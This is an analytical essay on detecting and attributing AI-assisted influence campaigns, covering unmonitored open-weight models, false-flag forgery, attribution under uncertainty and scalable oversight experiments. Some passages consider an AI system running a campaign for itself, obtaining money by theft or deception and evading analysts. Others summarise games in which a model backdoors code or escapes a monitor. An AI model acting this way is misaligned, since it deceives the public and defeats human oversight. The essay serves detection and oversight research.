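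### Models that nobody monitors

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers that make it work, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. The prompts and answers stay on that hardware, so no provider has a record of the planning. The developer also can't ban the user.

Some operators already work this way. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a person linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the same user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. According to the reports, the wider programme involved at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on its own machines. The refusal apparently did little to hinder the operators, and OpenAI learned about the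 wider programme because this user still preferred ChatGPT for editing.

That kind of luck is unlikely to last. As open-weight models improve, operators have less reason to bring even minor tasks to a company that keeps logs. The designer may give up some capability, but an older or smaller model can still write a comment or tidy up a report well. Planning is a harder case. If the strongest models are available only through companies that monitor their use, a designer must choose between better planning and privacy. A government that develops its own models, or a thief who steals a leading model's weights, doesn't face that choice.

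Running a model privately still requires computing power, but this is a weak clue because one server may be enough for a whole campaign. Suppose 1,000 personas each write 20 posts a day, and each post is 100 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments in which models process text). Together they write 2 million tokens a day. If the model also reads and reasons through 50 tokens for every one it posts, it processes about 100 million tokens a day, which a server that handles 5,000 tokens a second could do in under six hours. A cloud company would see only another customer renting a machine. If the operator owned the machine, the only trace would be the record of buying it.

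### What remains without a human operator

The Bangladeshi case comes closest to showing what a campaign looks like with very few people. One program sent Claude requests for fixed batches of 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image prompts, so the operator no longer had to type a request for each story. Other scripts turned the results into scheduled videos. He still needed 29 Claude accounts, cloud storage and somewhere to publish, and the rigid batches gave investigators a pattern to look for.

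To behave consistently for months, AI agents need written instructions and a memory, which leave records. Anthropic found doctrine files that users had reused almost word for word across hundreds of sessions. In a campaign it linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates, the file that set out the AI persona's mission also listed the senior officials who were to receive the work. Agents that share such a file can cooperate without contacting each other, which removes the staff messages that journalists might obtain. But the file describes the whole campaign, so anyone who gets it learns more than most employees would have known.

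The table compares a campaign in which people carry out a more capable designer's plan with one that the AI system runs by itself.

| Trace | What produces it | People carry out a better plan | The AI system runs the campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain and hosting records | Websites need a name and a server | Fewer links between sites | Remains |
| Payments | Suppliers want money | Harder to follow | Remains, unless the system steals what it needs |
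| Leaks by staff | People know the secret | Fewer people know it | Mostly vanishes, except among clients and hired helpers |
| Reports to superiors | Clients can't see the work | Shorter and better guarded | Shrinks, but agents keep memory files |
| Slips of language or identity | Habit, haste and fatigue | Rarer | Human slips vanish, though software has habits too |
| An AI provider's logs | The operator rents a model | Harder to recognise | Vanishes if the model runs privately |

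A large campaign can still be exposed even if slips become rarer. If an operator reveals something important once in 1,000 sessions, the chance of at least one slip in 2,000 sessions is about 86%. A designer that is ten times as careful cuts this to 18%, but if it uses the labour it saves to run ten times as many sessions, the chance returns to 86%. Staying hidden therefore depends partly on whether the designer or its client chooses not to expand the campaign.

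An AI system acting for itself would have no client who might confess and no employer to name. It would also start without a bank account, phone number or legal identity. It could earn money, deceive someone into providing money or steal access. Theft is realistic, since attackers in a cybercrime case in Anthropic's report used a key stolen from one company's AI service for about three weeks while they broke into others. But a theft victim may notice the bill, and a deceived helper, like the Dark Clark researchers, may eventually ask who they are working for.

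If such a system were still running on its developer's computers, the developer would have better evidence than any platform, including the system's instructions and every action it took through the developer's software. But the developer would have to be looking for a campaign by its own model as well as for misuse by customers.

### Who still has the data

Registrars, banks, platforms and AI companies each hold some of the surviving traces. Independent researchers have lost some of the access they once had. X withdrew its free research interface in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for following public posts across its platforms, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Both had let outsiders look for campaigns without asking permission each time.

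Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act is the main attempt to restore access. It covers services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. There were about 25 of these by September 2026, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), an account of a conference talk that called Article 40 helpful but imperfect. Researchers can ask for data that is already public on a service. Since October 2025, researchers vetted by a national regulator can also apply for non-public data if they are studying a systemic risk, such as a threat to elections.

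Compliance has been slow. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data. On 16 July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to fix this and gave it six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026). X has until January 2027, more than three years after it closed its free interface.

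Even a platform that complies may provide data of little use for finding campaigns. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, notes that neither the Act nor its detailed rules define "data", and argues that platforms use this to offer anonymised totals. Analysts could learn from a total that posts about an election doubled in a week, but not that 300 of the accounts logged in from the same device, because the platform has removed the information that would connect them.

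The EU's Digital Services Act has begun to apply to AI companies as well. In August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine and Reddit a very large platform (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Newly designated services have four months to comply, so OpenAI's duties begin at about the end of 2026. Vetted researchers could in principle request information about how people use ChatGPT to influence elections. They are unlikely to get the conversations in which operators plan campaigns, because these are private and the designation treats ChatGPT as a search engine. If operators run open-weight models privately, researchers have no provider to ask.

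Governments can compel companies and banks to produce records, but in 2025 the United States moved to close three offices that worked against foreign influence campaigns. In February, Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, which had investigated foreign campaigns and warned platforms about them. In April, Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the State Department office that had replaced the Global Engagement Center, the department's unit for countering foreign propaganda. In August, Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard announced plans to wind down the Foreign Malign Influence Center and move its remaining work elsewhere. Supporters of the cuts said such offices had encouraged the censorship of Americans.

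Without these units, the FBI and the intelligence agencies keep their legal powers but lose staff whose job was to notice a campaign and connect a foreign intelligence report with a suspicious account or payment. Brandt wants AI companies to publish regular threat reports, as social media companies already do, to give governments and researchers more leads. Those reports would help most with campaigns that still use a monitored model. The best lead on other campaigns may be a payment, and there may be no one assigned to trace it.

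## Naming the culprit when evidence can be forged

Suppose investigators trace the payment for leaflets opposing a dam to an account in the name of a rival energy company. The company may have paid for the campaign, or someone else may have opened the account to frame it. Planted evidence is an old problem in attribution, and it gets worse if the campaign's designer can predict which clues analysts will trust.

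### How analysts attribute a campaign

*Attributing Information Influence Operations* (Pamment and Smith, 2022) sorts evidence into three kinds. Technical evidence covers digital and financial traces, such as who owns a domain. Behavioural evidence concerns how the operators work, and contextual evidence concerns what they say, when they say it and who benefits. Microsoft's *An attribution model for influence operations* (2024) builds on this scheme.

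Most published attributions are second-hand. Pamment and Smith reviewed 59 reports on influence campaigns, of which 19 made their own attribution. Another 26 cited someone else's, and ten added evidence to an existing one. The original attribution usually came from a platform that had not published its technical records. If five research groups repeat a platform's conclusion, that is still one attribution, and any forged evidence that misled the platform has misled all five groups too.

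*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) argues that attribution is a matter of degree. In a hacking case, investigators ask how the intruders got in, what the whole operation looked like, and who was responsible and why. Certainty usually falls from one question to the next, because investigators can use log files to see how a break-in happened but have to judge motives. Analysts of influence campaigns often have no break-in to examine, so they start with less evidence.

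Analysts are supposed to state how confident they are in an attribution, but the terms they use don't have fixed meanings. Smith and colleagues compare several scales. On two of them, including Microsoft's, "high confidence" means 60–79% and "very high" means 80% or more. Yet in their worked example, "high" means at least 80%. A reader who sees only "high confidence" can't tell whether the chance of error is at most 20% or as much as 40%.

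The worked example is a campaign about corruption in Ukraine in late 2023. Analysts found 86 clusters of messages among more than 130,000 posts. The technical evidence included 223 bots and hundreds of sources affiliated with Russia. The behavioural evidence included instructions from a group called the Digital Army of Russia, and the contextual evidence was that the messages matched Russian state media. The evidence included no payment records or contracts. Smith and colleagues concluded that the campaign was "state-shaped to state-coordinated". These are two grades on Jason Healey's ten-step scale for cyberattacks, which runs from governments that try to stop an attack to governments whose own staff carry it out.

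The contextual evidence is weaker than it looks because the analysts had identified incidents as pro-Kremlin partly by their message, so the messages were bound to match the Kremlin's. The instructions are better evidence, since sincere critics of Ukrainian corruption would not normally take orders from a Russian group.

The European Union's diplomatic service, the European External Action Service (EEAS), grades media channels by how close they are to a state. It introduced this "exposure matrix" in its third report on foreign interference, by EEAS (2025). The following year's report, by EEAS (2026), sorts about 3,000 of the channels that it encountered most often:

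| Grade | Share of channels |
|---|---|
| Official state channels | 2.5% |
| State-controlled outlets | 7% |
| State-linked channels | 4.5% |
| State-aligned channels | 86% |

The EEAS does not attribute the aligned channels to anyone. It also left 65% of the 540 incidents it recorded in 2025 unattributed, although it saw signs of coordination with Russian or Chinese networks. The matrix usefully separates suspicion from proof, but most channels fall into the grade with the least proof.

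### What a clue is worth if someone may have planted it

Suppose analysts think there is a 25% chance that a particular government ran a campaign, or odds of 1 to 3. They then find a clue that appears in 80% of that government's campaigns and, by coincidence, in 4% of everyone else's. The likelihood ratio is 20, so the odds become 20 to 3 and the probability rises to 87%.

Now suppose that 37.5% of the other possible culprits plant this clue to frame the government. The clue then appears in 40% of their campaigns, through forgery in 37.5% and by coincidence in 2.5%. The likelihood ratio falls to 2, and the probability that the government is responsible falls to 40%.

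| Share of other culprits who plant the clue | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the government is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 87% |
| 5% | 9 | 75% |
| 37.5% | 2 | 40% |

Even rare forgery makes a clue much weaker evidence. If 5% of other culprits plant the clue, its likelihood ratio can't exceed 20, however unlikely it is to appear by coincidence.

More clues of the same kind hardly help. Three independent clues with a ratio of 20 each would have a combined ratio of 8,000. But if 5% of other culprits forge all three together, the combined ratio is only about 10, and the probability rises from 75% to 77%.

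The real culprit can also learn to remove the clue. If the clue then appears in only 20% of the government's campaigns and 40% of everyone else's, the likelihood ratio is 0.5, and finding the clue lowers the probability that the government is responsible from 25% to 14%.

Nobody knows how often evidence is forged, but analysts can estimate how hard each kind is to forge. This table lists the easiest first. The order is a rough judgement, and individual cases will differ.

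| Evidence | What a forger needs | Does greater intelligence help? |
|---|---|---|
| Talking points, timing and who benefits | The suspect's public statements | Yes |
| Language settings, slang and working hours | A few settings and a schedule | Yes |
| Known techniques, or code from the suspect's old work | Published case reports and samples | Yes |
| Internal memos with no independent confirmation | Knowledge of how the organisation writes | Yes |
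| Use of the suspect's own servers or accounts | A break-in or an accomplice | Partly |
| Payments that both the bank and the recipient confirm | Access to the suspect's money, or a false identity that passes the bank's checks | Partly |
| Orders that separate intelligence sources report | Control over several of those sources | Partly |

If an AI system can write a convincing ministry memo, every unconfirmed memo becomes weaker evidence, including the genuine ones. Bank records lose less of their value as evidence, because forging them takes access to the bank as well as skill. A bank account in the energy company's name is a fairly weak clue until the bank shows who opened it and where the money came from.

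Pamment and Smith warn that asking who benefits can mislead, because an actor can craft a campaign to look like someone else's. Although the question is easy for analysts to ask, a forger can plant a false answer with almost no effort.

### The malware that pointed to North Korea

The best-documented false flag of this kind was a hacking attack. In February 2018, malicious software called Olympic Destroyer disrupted thousands of computers supporting the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. Its file-erasing code resembled earlier work by Lazarus, a hacking group that researchers widely link to North Korea. Some security companies also saw similarities to software used by Chinese groups.

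Kaspersky, a Russian cybersecurity company, then found what looked like a much better clue. Microsoft's programming tools add a hidden record, called a Rich header, to each program they build, listing the tools used. The header in Olympic Destroyer's file-erasing program was identical to the one in an earlier Lazarus program.

But the header didn't match the program it was attached to. It listed Visual Studio 6, a set of tools from the 1990s, while the program referred to a Windows component that didn't exist then. The program's start-up code came from Visual Studio 2010, which the header didn't list. Kaspersky concluded that the attackers had copied the header from Lazarus.

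The company found another copy of the program, which the attackers appeared to have built less than two hours after the attack. This copy had a genuine header because, according to Kaspersky, the attackers were in a hurry and forgot to fake it.

Its analysts had been suspicious from the start because the match with Lazarus seemed "too good to be true". Their suspicion was good judgement in this case, but distrusting every perfect match would be a bad general rule. Careless culprits do leave perfect clues, and a culprit who knows that analysts distrust such clues could leave some on purpose to appear framed.

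Exposing the forgery did not reveal who was behind it. Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* called the attribution "still an open question", though it noted some methods that a Russian-speaking group had used before. In October 2020, 32 months after the attack, the United States charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency (US Department of Justice, *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged*, 2020). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre attributed the attack to a GRU unit "with high confidence", according to Silicon UK's *US DoJ Charges Six Russian GRU Officers For Cyberattacks*.

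The attackers could have avoided the mismatch by building the program with the old tools, which would have made the header genuine. Rid and Buchanan observed that the most convincing published evidence in the cases they examined came from operators' mistakes or from traces of their methods that they hadn't considered. A designer more capable than the analysts would make fewer mistakes and overlook fewer traces.

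Skill used to be a clue to who was behind an attack. Rid and Buchanan thought that few governments, and probably no one else, could have tested Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site. But in 2026 Anthropic wrote that sophistication in hacking "has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation". It had seen an activist with stolen access keys, several criminals and a state espionage operator each attack many victims. Each campaign would have needed many skilled people a year earlier.

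This probably applies to influence campaigns too, since a small firm can now produce fluent articles in 20 languages. But part of the argument about Stuxnet still holds. Its makers needed the right model of centrifuge to test it on, and a language model can't supply one. The equivalent in an influence campaign might be genuine unpublished government documents, or posts that respond to a ministry's announcement before the ministry makes it.

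### The theory of deception

Barton Whaley, an American scholar of military deception, argued in *Toward a General Theory of Deception* (1982) that every deception hides something real and shows something false. A deceiver can hide a thing by making it invisible, disguising it as something else or confusing the observer. To show something false, the deceiver can imitate a real thing, invent a new one or draw attention elsewhere. For example, a fake local newspaper disguises its client as a publisher and imitates a newsroom.

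In later work with Jeffrey Busby, Whaley argued that every deception leaves at least two incongruities, one from what it hides and one from what it shows. Olympic Destroyer fits this well. Its header left out the 2010 tools that had built the program and listed older tools whose code the program did not contain.

R. V. Jones, who led British scientific intelligence in the Second World War, reached a similar view partly by studying practical jokes. He argued that no imitation can be perfect without being the real thing, and that a fake is easier to detect through several channels at once. Telephone hoaxes are easy because the hoaxer only has to fake a voice. Allied bombers dropped strips of foil that looked like aircraft on German radar, but the strips wouldn't have fooled anyone who could also see or hear them.

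This is a reason for analysts to compare posts with payments, hosting records and what witnesses remember. But if the designer of a deception controls most of the channels that analysts consult, agreement among those channels makes the deception more convincing.

In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), the CIA veteran Richards Heuer described how people tend to perceive what they expect and to see central direction behind events that are really coincidence or confusion. He also described how an impression can persist after the evidence for it has been discredited. An analyst who has spent ten years on Russian campaigns is at risk of all three errors, and so is easier to deceive with what looks like another Russian campaign than with something new.

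Heuer's remedy was the analysis of competing hypotheses. Analysts list every plausible explanation, compare each piece of evidence with all of them, and concentrate on evidence that would be surprising under some explanations but not others. They then try to eliminate explanations instead of collecting support for a favourite. Applied to Olympic Destroyer, it gives something like this:

| Evidence | Lazarus made the program | Another group framed Lazarus | Lazarus staged a clumsy frame-up of itself |
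|---|---|---|---|
| Similar code for erasing files | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Identical header | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Header contradicts the program | Doesn't fit | Fits | Fits |
| Later copy with a genuine header | Hard to explain | Fits | Fits |

The similarities to Lazarus don't help analysts choose between these explanations. The contradiction rules out the simple one, but it is consistent with both another group framing Lazarus and Lazarus staging the frame-up itself. Staging was initially less likely because it is so convoluted, but analysts needed evidence from outside the program to go further.

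A good forger can exploit the method because it gives the most weight to evidence that contradicts an explanation. The campaign's designer therefore gains most by forging an alibi for the real client. One forged record that seems to rule out the client could mislead analysts more than a dozen that incriminate someone else.

### Does every deception leave a clue analysts can use?

Whaley's claim is reassuring only if it implies that analysts will discover a deception. For that to happen, the campaign must contain something false that differs from the real thing, analysts must be able to observe the difference, and they must recognise what it means.

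Some campaigns contain very little that is false. When the personas recruited sincere residents to oppose the dam, the only deception was in the first conversations and in hiding the client.

Jones was right that an imitation differs from the real thing, but the two may differ only in their history. If the makers of Olympic Destroyer had used the old tools, the header would have been correct in every detail, and false only in suggesting that Lazarus had used them. No examination of the file could have exposed that. Someone would have had to watch the programmers or obtain their messages.

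Many differences can be observed only with access that investigators lack. For example, researchers can't compel banks to share payment records.

Recognising incongruities is the hardest part, because honest organisations have many of them. A genuine campaign group may have a website registered last week, a treasurer who uses a false name online and a donor who wants to stay anonymous.

A designer with a good model of the analysts can also supply an innocent explanation for each oddity. If the personas all use the same phrase, the designer could arrange for a minor celebrity to use it publicly first. Or the designer could plant a false culprit for analysts to find, such as a small troll farm with the language settings of the usual suspect. Analysts who uncovered it would feel they had seen through the deception, and might stop investigating.

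Before the Normandy landings in 1944, German commanders already expected an invasion near Calais, so the Allies used double agents, false radio traffic and dummy equipment to support that belief. Many details didn't fit, but the expectation of a Calais landing explained most of what the Germans saw.

Whaley's rule is plausible as a claim about deceptions, but much less plausible as a guarantee that analysts will detect them. Still, it suggests looking first at suppliers' records, which a campaign's designer can't easily influence.

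### Campaigns with no client to name

Attribution usually assumes that somebody wanted the campaign. When a firm sells influence, good technical evidence may identify only the firm and not its client, as happened with the LKM network. Pamment and Smith found that most platform takedowns attribute campaigns to proxies instead of governments. Their example is the Internet Research Agency, which probably acted on the Russian government's behalf. Because the government did not own the agency, Vladimir Putin could disown its work.

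Attribution is harder when a firm has several clients. It may use the same accounts and servers for a mining company in March and a political party in June. The shared infrastructure then links the two campaigns but doesn't show any connection between the clients. Contextual evidence can also mislead, since a firm may post unrelated material to make its accounts look normal. The contract would show who hired the firm, but a careful firm might deal only with an intermediary and not know who the final client is.

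An AI system could run an influence campaign for itself, with no client behind it. All nine influence cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report had human operators, so analysts should initially treat this explanation as unlikely. It would also be hard to confirm, because a campaign with no client could leave the same records as one with a well-hidden client. Heuer warned against rejecting the possibility of deception merely because no evidence of it has turned up, since a good deception is designed to leave none. Analysts likewise shouldn't rule out a client merely because they haven't found one.

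Asking who benefits would be little help here. Analysts know roughly what a government wants, but they might not know what the AI system was trying to achieve. The system could also have adopted a human client's apparent goals as cover. A human client who was caught could claim that the software had exceeded its instructions.

Healey's scale suggests a more practical approach because it covers who bears responsibility for an attack as well as who carried it out. A government can bear some responsibility for an attack it ignored or failed to stop. By analogy, investigators could ask who ran the AI system, who gave it accounts and money, and who could have shut it down. These questions have answers even if nobody wanted the campaign, although if the system ran on stolen computers, only the thief or the system itself could be held responsible.

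### Acting without a name, and accusing the wrong one

Platforms can remove a network of fake accounts without knowing who created it, because their rules concern deceptive behaviour. Analysts can also track an unknown culprit. The EEAS uses the term "information manipulation set" for tools, techniques and resources that seem to come from the same actor, even an unidentified one. Grouping them helps analysts recognise the culprit's next campaign, unless the culprit builds each campaign from scratch. An AI system could do that more easily than a human team, whose habits carry over from one job to the next.

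Publicity can also work when no culprit is named. Rid and Buchanan describe two hacking operations, Miniduke and Icefog, that disappeared after Kaspersky exposed them, although its reports named no suspect or country. The operators of another, NetTraveler, moved their servers and carried on. After a security company named a Chinese military unit, the activity it had exposed stopped for 41 days and stayed below normal until nearly 160 days after the report. A delay that long would matter a great deal to a campaign trying to influence an election.

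In its 2026 report, the EEAS also proposes using sanctions, law enforcement and regulation to put pressure on the intermediaries and service providers that campaigns depend on. Authorities then need to name only the supplier. But some suppliers do not know what they are supporting, and cutting off a hosting company may affect thousands of honest customers.

Analysts can also warn the people a campaign has approached. They could tell the residents opposing the dam that the neighbours who brought them together never existed, and the residents could then decide whether they still object to it.

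None of this punishes the client. Rid and Buchanan note that almost any legal, diplomatic or military response requires an identified offender. Without one, a government can make campaigns more expensive but can't give the particular client a reason to stop.

A wrong accusation punishes someone innocent and lets the real culprit continue. Pamment and Smith list libel claims as a risk, and Smith and colleagues expect organisations connected to Russia's influence apparatus to challenge attributions in court. The accuser also loses credibility, which makes its next accusation easier to dismiss even if it is correct. If the campaign was really a domestic protest movement, its members may face suspicion as foreign agents long after a retraction.

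If a wrong accusation does C units of harm and a correct one does B units of good, accusing is worthwhile only if the probability of being right is above C / (B + C). This threshold is 80% if the harm is four times the good, and 90% if it is nine times the good. The 87% in the earlier example would justify an accusation in the first case but not the second.

The designer can therefore aim to make analysts doubt the clue, which is easier than framing someone convincingly. If analysts believe that even 5% of other culprits would plant the clue, the 87% falls to 75% and neither accusation is justified. Every publicised forgery makes planted clues seem more likely, so it also helps culprits who have never forged anything.

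According to Smith and colleagues, political leaders sometimes avoid naming a culprit despite strong evidence and sometimes name one on weaker evidence. A forger who understands this would frame a suspect the government already wants to accuse.

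## Analysts helped by AI: what scalable oversight research shows

A designer who is more capable than any analyst may still be less capable than a team of analysts with AI systems of their own. Analysts with weaker AI tools could catch a stronger system if AI can do much of their work and if checking a clue is easier than hiding it. For example, a designer running 70 websites has to hide the links between them for months, while an analyst who suspects that two of them share a server can often find out with one lookup.

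AI safety researchers study a related problem called scalable oversight, which is how weaker overseers can supervise stronger AI systems. Their experiments are mostly about judging whether an AI system's answer is correct, and they don't involve influence campaigns. But they measure how often a weaker party sees through a stronger one, and what kinds of help make that more likely.

### Debate and consultancy

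Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge less capable than either. Each can attack the weakest step in the other's case, until the dispute comes down to something small enough for the judge to check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a computer program. One system writes the code and the other looks for bugs. They disagree about what one function returns, then about one step inside it, and finally about which version of a software library is in use. The judge can look up the version without understanding the rest of the code.

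An analyst could use debate in a similar way. One model might argue that 100 accounts opposing a dam belong to a single campaign, and another that they belong to independent residents. If the dispute depends on whether two accounts posted a photograph before anyone had published it, the analyst can check that without following the statistics.

The usual baseline for debate is consultancy, in which one AI system argues for an answer and the judge can question it, but nobody argues the other side. In many experiments, researchers assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, object that this makes it too easy for debate to look good, since a judge who hears both sides should do better than one who hears only the wrong side half the time. If the consultant chooses its own answer instead,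 a judge could score well without overseeing anything, just by believing whatever it wrote, because current models are usually right.

One proposed way to compare oversight methods is to measure how much better an AI system does with the judge by telling the truth than by lying. If the judge gives an honest system's answer a probability of 0.8 and a lying system's answer 0.6, the advantage of honesty is ln 0.8 − ln 0.6, or about 0.29. In a small test on 100 school maths problems, debate gave honesty the largest advantage. Consultancy, in which the judge questions a single AI system, did worse than leaving the judge to decide alone, apparently because the questioning made the judge easier to manipulate. The test used only one judge model, and the lying systems lied because the researchers told them to. Still, the consultancy result is a reason for analysts not to judge a suspicious persona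 by chatting with it.

### Four games between a Houdini and a Guard

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how oversight changes with the abilities of both sides. They had language models play four games in which a "Houdini" tries to get past a "Guard":

- **Mafia:** One player secretly belongs to the Mafia and five are villagers, who play as Guards. The Mafia player eliminates someone each night. By day, the surviving players discuss their suspicions and vote someone out.
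- **Debate:** Two Houdinis argue for opposing answers to a question, and the Guard picks one.
- **Backdoor Code:** The Houdini alters a working program so that it fails on one particular input, and the Guard inspects the code for tampering.
- **Wargames:** The Houdini plays an AI system trying to escape from a fictional company, and the Guard plays its monitor. Another model narrates the story and decides whether the escape succeeded.

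The researchers rated the players with Elo, a system from chess. If the Houdini's rating is higher than the Guard's by some gap, the Guard's chance of winning is:

1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

The Guard wins half the time when the ratings are equal, 24% of the time when it is 200 points behind, and 9% when it is 400 behind.

Each model had separate ratings as a Guard and as a Houdini in each game. The researchers measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. They assumed that a model needs some minimum general ability to play a game properly, and that above this minimum its skill rises in a straight line until it reaches a ceiling, as in noughts and crosses, where perfect players always draw. The slope of the line depends on the game and the role, so a 400-point gap in general ability can produce a much larger or smaller gap in a particular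 game.

In Mafia, more capable models played both roles better, but villagers improved more. In Debate and Wargames, more capable Guards won more often, while more capable Houdinis did about as well as weaker ones. The Debate result may be less encouraging than it looks. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confirmation bias* that the questions stayed equally hard throughout, so the more capable judges may simply have known more of the answers.

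In Backdoor Code, greater ability helped the Houdinis much more than the Guards because more capable Houdinis more often wrote backdoors that worked. Their working backdoors were no more likely to escape the Guard than those written by weaker models. If influence campaigns are similar, some of a designer's extra ability will make its campaigns more effective without making them harder to find. But the models in this experiment were much weaker than current ones, and their backdoors were often obvious to people.

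### Nested oversight

A Guard too weak to oversee a much stronger system directly could oversee it in stages. In nested oversight, a trusted model vets a slightly stronger one, which is then trusted to vet the next. Every stage has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage.

Suppose Guards have an advantage of 400 points over equally capable Houdinis, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role. A Guard then has a 50% chance against a Houdini that is 400 points more capable. Splitting that gap into two stages of 200 points gives a 76% chance of success at each stage and 58% overall. The overall chance falls to 56% with three stages and 52% with four, because each extra stage is another chance to fail. If neither role has an advantage, nested oversight lowers the chance of success, from 9% with one stage to 6% with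 two.

Engels and colleagues used the slopes from their experiments to estimate the best achievable success rate for a gap of 400 points in general ability:

| Game | Role that gains more from general ability | Success of nested oversight at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Guard | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Guard | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Guard | 9.4% |

The rates in the table give the chance of succeeding at every stage, using the best number of stages, for a given gap in general ability. They differ from the 9% that the Elo formula gives for a 400-point gap because the 9% is the chance of winning one game when the gap is in skill at that game.

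The 51.7% for Debate is also barely better than chance, since the judge chooses between two answers. Engels and colleagues found that success generally fell as the gap grew, with Debate levelling off at about 50%. The estimates are extrapolations, because the most and least capable models in the experiments were only 274 points apart and nobody has run the stages one after another.

### How close is Mafia to a real search?

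Of the four games, Mafia is the most like looking for an influence campaign, because the villagers have to find a hostile player who is pretending to be one of them. Ability helped the villagers more than it helped the hostile player, which is encouraging because it means analysts should gain if they and the campaign's designers move to better models at the same pace. But the 13.5% figure suggests that analysts who fall well behind would usually lose.

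The villagers also have several advantages that analysts lack. They know that exactly one of the six players is hostile, whereas a platform may have one campaign among 10,000 communities. Every player has to speak, but a campaign's personas can stay silent. The game ends when the villagers vote out the right player, so they learn that they were right, while analysts may never find out whether they were. Removing a real protest movement from a platform also does much more harm than voting out an innocent villager.

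In other ways, the villagers have a harder job than analysts. They have little to go on except conversation and votes, while analysts can examine hosting records and payments. A campaign may also have a thousand accounts whose coordination could expose it, whereas a single Mafia player has no accomplices. The 13.5% is therefore a poor estimate of the chance of catching a campaign.

### When a critic helps a weaker judge

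Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested debate with newer models on programming problems and logic puzzles. One instance of the stronger model proposed a solution and argued for it. In debate, but not in consultancy, another instance acted as a critic and was free to agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct.

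Debate raised the judge's F1 score, averaged over correct and incorrect solutions, by 7 to 16 points out of 100 in three of the five pairs of models tested. Judges in these pairs accepted incorrect solutions less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points, and rejected about as many correct ones as before. Debate made no measurable difference in the other two pairs.

Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling whether a solution was correct and the judge checked the critic's objections. In one of the unsuccessful pairs, the judge verified 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy but only 16% to 31% with a critic present, because it summarised the critic's opinion instead of checking it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and Elasky and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis.

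The experiment also supports the premise that checking a solution is easier than producing one. The same model solved 60% to 74% of the problems but correctly judged 76% to 91% of solutions. However, every pair had this advantage, including the two that debate didn't help.

Later rounds of argument did not improve the judge's accuracy, so a single critique was enough. An analyst could copy this with little effort. One model would propose a suspicious network, another would write the strongest objection to calling it a campaign, and the analyst would check that objection against the records. This should reduce wrongful accusations, but it can't help find a campaign the first model missed.

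### People who check an AI system's answers

People can fail to check an AI system's work even when they have time and a reason to. In the first of two studies by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people each answered four questions about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They could discuss the questions with a chatbot whose initial answers were right 75% of the time. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have done better by accepting all of the chatbot's initial answers.

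Half of the participants also saw the chatbot's arguments for both possible answers. They did no better overall, but they were right more often when the chatbot was wrong. Analysts who worry about an AI system's mistakes could therefore ask it for the best case on each side before reading its verdict.

People had much more time in the second study. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each assessed 48 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. The research made them more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones. Some of them also had a list of research questions from the model, but it didn't improve their accuracy. They were right 73% to 74% of the time, again slightly below the model's 75%.

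Ten other people did the research without seeing the model's answers and also averaged 73%. Two of them beat all 106 participants who had seen the answers. The group is too small to prove that people work better alone, but the result is a good reason for at least one analyst on each case to reach a conclusion before seeing the AI system's. Intelligence analysts already tend to see what they expect, and a confident AI verdict shapes their expectations.

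Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which teams of people and AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. But when people were better than the AI, the team outperformed both. Analysts are likely to add most when they have something the model lacks, such as a former employee's account of who gave the orders.

### What questioning can verify

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) sets out conditions under which a person can verify a claim without understanding the argument for it. The claim must be definitely true or false, and each check must have a known minimum chance of exposing a false claim, however cleverly the AI system answers.

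Their example is a conference schedule that supposedly has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, such as a speaker's two sessions not overlapping, and checks randomly chosen requirements against fixed records. If there are J requirements and the schedule breaks one of them, each check has a 1/J chance of finding the conflict. The schedule therefore has a (1 − 1/J)^n chance of passing n correct checks.

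Checking requirements at random can be slow. If a schedule has 100 requirements and a person performs 90% of checks correctly, it takes more than 300 random checks to reduce the risk of accepting a bad schedule to 5%. If the person's errors were independent, checking the whole list twice would be quicker and more reliable.

Random checks work much better when a false claim is wrong in many places. Suppose an organisation claims that 300 accounts belong to 300 real members, but 30 of them are fake. If an investigator reliably checks 20 accounts at random, the chance of finding at least one fake is nearly 90%. If only one account is fake, the chance of finding it is about 7%.

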